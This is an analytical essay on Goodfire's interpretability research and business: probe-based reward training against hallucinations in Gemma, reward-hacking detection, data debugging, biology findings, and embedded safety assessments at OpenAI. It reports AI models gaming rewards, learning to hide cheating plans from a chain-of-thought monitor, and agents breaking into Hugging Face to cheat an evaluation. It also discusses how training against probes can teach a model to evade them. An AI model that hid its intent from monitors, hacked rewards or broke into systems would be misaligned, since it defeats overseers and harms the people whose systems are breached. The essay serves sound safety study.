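Goodfire has published one experiment in detail, which it calls the first concrete demonstration of intentional design. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, tried to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact, in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They used ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that comes from probes, and didn't split up gradients. The experiment is therefore evidence about training on an interpretability signal, but little evidence about choosing what a model learns from each example.

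The team started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemma answered them, and a stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. The team then trained two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find the claims and one to predict whether Gemini would label a claim false. These probes can weigh information from many tokens, unlike the weighted sums in the AlphaZero study.

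When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt that asks it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Gemini graded many of these responses, and the team trained two more probes to imitate the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma judged whether the response was readable and on topic. Because the terms multiply, gibberish earns almost nothing even if the probe scores it highly. The team also adjusted the rewards to keep corrections and retractions at about 60 to 40, since retracting is easier to learn.

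The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text the model in training had written. If they had read the activations of the model in training, that model could have learned to keep writing the same falsehoods but change its activations so that the probes no longer detected them. With a frozen copy, it could influence the score only through its text. The team also didn't backpropagate through the probes, which would have produced gradients specifying exactly how to change the model's activations to raise the score. McGrath calls backpropagating through the probes an "extremely bad idea".

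The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on the probes still running when the model is in use. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction like this:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer makes it more accurate in the rest | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |

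The system reached 58% only by also generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to help choose one. Gemma without the new training, but with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted into its answers, reached roughly 31%. The training clearly helped, but the trained model alone reached only 10%.

In one test with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Of the ones they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. Even so, the reward probes were much better at picking out good responses than Gemma was when the team asked it to grade its own from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the gap was nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations apparently contain information about its mistakes that it can't reliably report.

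Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within one percentage point of the original. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The drop is small but awkward for a method meant to improve factual accuracy. The model's answers contained about 63 checkable claims both before and after training, so it didn't simply learn to say less. Inserting many corrections sometimes made an answer degenerate into nonsense.

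The final evaluation used much the same Gemini system that had supplied the training labels, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could affect both. The team audited samples by hand to guard against this.

### The most forbidden technique

The main objection is that training against an interpretability signal can destroy the signal. For example, a probe might detect nine out of ten kinds of deceptive model. If a developer uses it only as a final test, a pass is reassuring. But if training keeps changing the model until the probe no longer detects deception, the model may have become honest, or deceptive in the tenth way. The probe gives the same result in both cases, so the developer becomes more confident in the model even though the test no longer works. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

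OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised a model for having plans to cheat on tasks in its chain of thought. The model cheated less at first, then went back to cheating without writing down its plans. While cheating was still rewarded, the penalty mostly taught the model to hide its intent.

Choosing lessons from each gradient might avoid this, since no detector supplies a reward. Satya Benson raised that possibility in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. A user called JBlack replied that it would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every component of the gradient, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. This seems to describe the risk correctly, and the evidence that sparse autoencoders miss much of what a model computes makes the risk more serious. But the argument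 doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, partly defended the general idea in the same discussion. He argued that people feel compassion when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain seems to connect rewards to its own beliefs, and that compassion usually lasts into old age. He thinks some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be very good and others terrible. He expects the theory that tells them apart to look quite different from Goodfire's work, on which he gave no opinion.

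McGrath agrees that the danger is real but argues that it depends on the method. After training, the hallucination team ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, and the probes selected good responses about as well as they did on the frozen copy. If the model had learned to hide its mistakes from the probes, they should have done worse. McGrath concludes that in this case it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

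But the team stopped training when the model's text started to become incoherent, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do to a model that stayed coherent. The team could also check for evasion because Gemini could look facts up, but there is no way to look up whether a model is secretly deceptive, which is the case the critics care about most.

Other experiments have gone worse. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution about a study by FAR AI, a safety research organisation, in which backpropagating through a probe failed immediately and weak probes put less pressure on the model to behave better. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added that probe to the reward,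 so accuracy alone is evidently not enough to make a probe safe to train on.

McGrath also proposes training with some interpretability tools and testing with different ones. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and he suggests sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition. A final test can take much longer, so it could use AI agents that investigate the model, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

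He concedes that this works only as far as the tools differ. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and a model that stopped fitting that assumption could evade all of them at once. He is more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles. As with the AlphaZero probes, though, a powerful tool may compute an answer itself instead of reading it from the model. It might still be useful for detecting problems, but its outputs would be harder to trust as explanations.

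McGrath doesn't think anyone should use these methods to train a frontier model yet. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his first principle would be to do no harm, because Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a final test and he wouldn't want to spoil that test. He would first want serious auditing games, in which investigators look for flaws that others have planted in a model, to show that the training hadn't made flaws harder to find. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't currently recommend using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and thinks it's possible that nobody ever should.

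### McGrath and his critics on LessWrong

Goodfire announced a new funding round the day McGrath's essay appeared, and the news started an argument on LessWrong in *themanxloiner's shortform*. One commenter said Goodfire's whole value lay in measuring misalignment and training against the measurement, and expected the company to make interpretability harder overall. The commenter also defended the slow cycle of training and testing that McGrath wants to replace. Developers can't currently use a model's internals to guide training, the commenter argued, so they have some assurance that training hasn't optimised those internals to look good.

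McGrath replied that he would endorse using the technique in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for keeping training tools separate from testing tools. The commenter said this substantially changed their view, because they had assumed that Goodfire meant to sell the methods to frontier developers almost immediately. They agreed that somebody should measure how large the risks are, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, partly because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath accepted that this was a barrier to trust and said that the company no longer included such agreements in its default paperwork.

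They also disagreed about how much the company depends on this work. Neel Nanda thought that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic was unconvinced, citing the essay and conversations with people who knew the company. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. McGrath admitted that he hadn't worked out how a safe version of the technique would reach the models where it mattered.

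Some people in AI safety also worry that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. McGrath writes in the Goodfire essay that he doesn't want to build such a system and that Goodfire isn't trying to. Goodfire's aim of scientific abundance requires only tools for learning from existing specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Since other companies seem to be racing towards superintelligence anyway, he wants to speed up the development of alignment methods that might keep pace.

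This addresses Goodfire's intentions better than it addresses the technique's effects. McGrath hopes that intentional design will let a model learn from one example what might now take a hundred. If he is right, any developer who adopts the technique could also make models more capable with the same data.

### Monitoring and data debugging

A developer can use a probe to monitor a model without training on the probe's output. When the probe flags a problem, a person or program responds, for example by stopping the run. If the developer does train on the output, the probe's score helps determine how the model's parameters change. The hallucination study used probes in both ways, but the probes that flagged claims were different from those that supplied the reward.

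Goodfire's later work on reward hacking focuses on monitoring. Reward hacking means scoring well by a shortcut that doesn't do what was wanted, such as stealing the answers to a test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that less dramatic cases are extremely common. The researchers tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three AI agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task).

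Some of the behaviour in that range is fairly mild. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to write an original one. These are worth catching, but they are much less serious than breaking into another company.

To find an internal signal of reward hacking, the researchers wrote simple examples of code with and without it, averaged the model's activations over each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a concept direction. They then searched internet text for passages whose activations lay furthest along that direction. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and not in normal use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image so it could cheat later. Neither resembles the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like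 gaming a measure. But this evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the direction causes the cheating or justify the word "know" in the title.

Goodfire says its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading a model's chain of thought, and generalize well beyond their training data. Their usefulness also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts. If 700 of 1,000 rollouts contain hacks, the probe raises 630 correct alarms and 15 false ones. If only one rollout does, the probe raises about 50 false alarms and at most one correct one. Reward hacking at today's rates is therefore much easier to detect reliably than rare deception.

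Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause runs and find broken or impossible tasks that reward cheating, so developers can fix them before training continues. This removes the incentive to cheat and keeps the probe's score out of the reward. Training could still select for cheating that the probe misses if developers fix only the tasks where it fires. That pressure should be much weaker than if the model were rewarded directly for not triggering the probe.

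Developers can also check data before training for examples that would teach a model bad behavior. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, described how Goodfire did this with Ai2's Olmo 3 model. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better. Preference training had made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the response marked as better encouraged compliance and the other discouraged it. The researchers then tested targeted changes meant to reduce the problem while keeping the other improvements.

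The method, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, can also predict changes before a full training run. It predicted that preference training would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This unintended change is harmless, but developers would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

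## Scientific partnerships, products and the commercial case

Goodfire also wants to use interpretability to make scientific discoveries, which McGrath calls scientific abundance. Some specialised models now outperform human experts, so they may contain knowledge that scientists don't have, and people might learn it by studying what the models compute. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's February 2026 post about a new funding round, calls the AlphaZero work with grandmasters the first proof of concept.

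A model's discoveries are harder to check in biology than in chess. Playing on will show whether an odd bishop move is good, but it takes experiments to tell whether a pattern inside a biological model reflects how organisms work or only how somebody collected the data.

### Evo 2: finding known biology

An early test was Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, one of the four chemical letters A, C, G and T. Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life. Its predictions can help identify harmful mutations. Evolution tends to remove these, so a mutation that sharply lowers the probability the model assigns to a gene's sequence is more likely to be harmful.

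Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from one layer of Evo 2 and compared its features with biologists' existing annotations of well-studied genomes. Balsam and other Goodfire researchers reported several matches in Arc's paper on Evo 2, which they co-wrote. Some features mark the boundaries between exons and introns, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out before making a protein. Others correspond to sites where proteins attach to switch genes on or off, or to structures such as helices in the proteins that genes encode. One feature is active on prophages, which are virus DNA embedded in a bacterium's genome. It is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of virus DNA that bacteria keep to recognise later infections, so it seems to track where the DNA came from.

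With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match something by coincidence. But the exon and intron features also worked on DNA from a woolly mammoth, which wasn't in the training data, and a coincidental match would be unlikely to work on new DNA.

Later in 2025, Goodfire studied how Evo 2 represents evolutionary relatedness among bacteria. Each species has a typical point in the space of activations, and these points lie near a curved surface. The distance between two species along this surface roughly tracks their distance on the evolutionary tree that biologists have built by comparing genes, and it does so better than the straight-line distance. Sparse autoencoders describe activations with separate straight directions, so they could easily break such a surface into many features and miss its overall shape.

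The researchers could check these results against existing knowledge, so the results validate the tools but aren't discoveries. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, went further in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, crediting the tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2. The examples above are all things biologists already knew about. A feature that matches nothing known might be new biology or noise, and comparing it with existing annotations can't show which.

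### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Goodfire's best candidate for a real discovery came in January 2026, from work with Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human genetic data. Each token stands for a nucleotide or a methyl group, a chemical tag on DNA that affects which genes are active.

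Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and one blood sample contains millions of them. Prima Mente built a classifier that uses these fragments to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. It combines Pleiades's activations for individual fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines those into a summary of the person. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. Doctors had diagnosed about half of them with the disease, and the rest were similar in age and sex. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the classifier's performance as comparable to that of leading protein biomarkers. But Prima Mente didn't know which signals the classifier was using.

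Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. As with AlphaZero, this shows only that the layer contains the information. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to trace the classifier's predictions back to features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

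Earlier research had connected Alzheimer's with changes in methylation, and Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

The researchers also found that fragment lengths lie along a U-shaped curve in activation space. They think Pleiades may represent some lengths with extra precision, including 167 base pairs, which is about the length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool plus a short linker. The evidence is hard to assess because they describe the curvature at 167 as a low point in one passage and a peak in another.

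In the more important test, which didn't use Pleiades, the team computed seven simple statistics about fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This produced 2,478 candidate measurements, and with only 81 people, some would separate the sick from the healthy by luck. The team therefore drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the measurements that were useful in at least 90 resamples. They combined the 11 remaining measurements in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

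Resampling the same 81 people can't remove a coincidence present in the whole group, so the result depends heavily on the test with 25 new people. They came from a separate cohort that differed in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. Goodfire scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

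| Signals used | AUROC on the new cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its interval lies above 0.5, but how much is very uncertain because the interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. The interval also overlaps so much with the one for methylation that the study can't firmly establish which signal is better.

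The final classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51). Goodfire thinks this suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to all neurodegenerative diseases. The classifier could also have produced this result if it had learned some quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were handled, but then it should also have done poorly on the separate Alzheimer's cohort.

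Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Calling it major seems premature. The people in the study came from a narrow range of places and backgrounds, and Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict the disease only because it correlates with something else. Establishing a biological mechanism would take laboratory experiments. A clinical blood test would also have to work in much larger and more varied groups, including people whose memory problems have other causes. Validation in larger cohorts was under way when Goodfire published.

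In the same write-up, Goodfire makes a more modest claim that holds up better, describing interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage", which means deciding what to test first. Anyone could have tested fragment length without looking inside a model, but there were thousands of other things to test, and the model's internals pointed to this one.

### Why customers would pay

Prima Mente was also an ideal type of paying customer, a company with an accurate model that it couldn't explain. According to Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, an explanation had commercial value because Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time. It needed specific ones to validate before it could move towards approval by the US drug regulator, and Goodfire's scientists joined its team to find them.

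Ho expects AI to run things like power grids and to make large investment decisions, and he thinks the people responsible will want more than a good record on tests before they trust it. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he compared this to developing a drug. A clinical trial shows how patients respond, but a company would also want to know how the body processes the drug, because that helps predict what will happen in patients unlike those in the trial.

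Roelof Botha, one of Ho's interviewers, objected that people have often profited from technology before they understood it. Ho agreed and gave the example of the steam engine. Early engines sometimes exploded because nobody understood thermodynamics, and they became safer and better once people did. But Ho also said that the engines had already started the Industrial Revolution by then. This is awkward for Goodfire, because its customers might do very well for a long time without understanding their models. Its argument is strongest for customers like Prima Mente, which want the explanation itself, and for those whose failures would be very expensive.

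McGrath wants customers partly for scientific reasons. He started the company to find out what interpretability is good for, and a customer with a broken model is a tougher judge of that than a researcher choosing examples for a paper. Goodfire also says that work on real models gives it empirical feedback. Outsiders see only part of that feedback, though, because a company has little reason to publicize a method that failed for a customer.

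The paid work is also evidence on whether Goodfire's business depends on training models with interpretability, the practice its critics fear most. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that nothing he had seen from Goodfire involving a real customer was about this kind of training.

### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first platform, Ember, began as a tool for steering language models. By the time of the Prima Mente project, Goodfire was using the name for scientific work that its researchers helped customers do on their own models. In its February 2026 post, Goodfire invited only "a few select design partners".

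Silico, which followed in April 2026, is meant to let customers do more of this themselves. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes a shared workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. Customers can check whether a prediction depends on real biology or on an accident of the dataset. They can also look for internal faults, such as undertraining or features that have collapsed into one another, before these cause bad results. Goodfire lists no prices and asks customers to request access.

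On the same page, Goodfire also promises better performance. It says that the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable, and that customers can get models to generalise further from the same data or less. This is a sensible offer to a company that trains medical models, but it also means that the worry about interpretability speeding up AI development applies to something Goodfire already sells, whatever happens to intentional design.

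Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses Goodfire's technology for a more routine job, detecting personal data in text. Probes suit this work because they are tiny compared with a language model, so they add almost no delay. They can also flag individual tokens, which lets software remove a phone number and leave the rest of a message alone. It is harder to make probes work in several languages, and on real messages when they were trained on synthetic ones. Success here is useful evidence that activations can support a reliable product. It is weaker evidence that probes can detect deception, which is harder for a person to verify than whether a string of digits is a phone number.

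Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million in a round led by B Capital, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Anthropic invested in the 2025 round, though Goodfire didn't disclose the amount. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the study of models' internal mechanisms "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

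### Goodfire inside OpenAI

In February 2026, critics asked McGrath whether the leading AI developers would be among Goodfire's main customers, and he thought it highly unlikely. He wrote that they are "terrible customers" commercially, because there are very few of them and each would want exclusive rights. A deal would have to be enormous to be worth making, which would give the developer a strong incentive to copy the technology and cut Goodfire out. He still wouldn't promise to turn them away, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly benign, and because a safe training method would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that mattered. One critic expected a frontier developer to start as a partner and then buy Goodfire.

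OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. They discussed both a partnership and a sale at more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

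According to the account Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world or worth more money, and he leaves readers to judge the motive.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Goodfire and three other AI safety and research organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company as assessors. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, and that Goodfire will also publish findings as the collaboration progresses.

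Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad the company is getting more help with interpretability. Comparing Goodfire's terms with those of two other assessors supports his reading. Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises an independent assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, with insights for the public as well as the company. According to OpenAI's summary, Goodfire is committed to publishing something, but not to giving a public verdict on any particular question.

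Critics think the programme is too restricted. Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

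More access wouldn't settle whether Goodfire can be an independent check on OpenAI. As a supplier, Goodfire has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer and in making its own tools look effective. If its probes stopped finding a fault after OpenAI tried to train it away, Goodfire would have a commercial interest in believing that the fault was gone rather than that the probes could no longer detect it. Goodfire also has a shareholder, Anthropic, that competes directly with OpenAI.

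Goodfire has a reasonable answer to part of this. If McGrath is right that frontier developers are poor customers, the company can make its money from biology and enterprise software and risk losing OpenAI's goodwill. Turning down $5 billion, if the report is correct, is stronger evidence of that than a statement of principle would be. The faults that matter most are also in models whose internals outsiders can't access, so a group that refused to work with the developers would have to leave those faults for the developers' own staff to find.

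Making models safer and independently judging their safety may be jobs for different organisations, just as a factory's maintenance engineers aren't expected to issue its safety certificate. By OpenAI's own description, Goodfire is helping to make the models safer, so the reports from Apollo and Transluce are the first place to look for an independent judgement.
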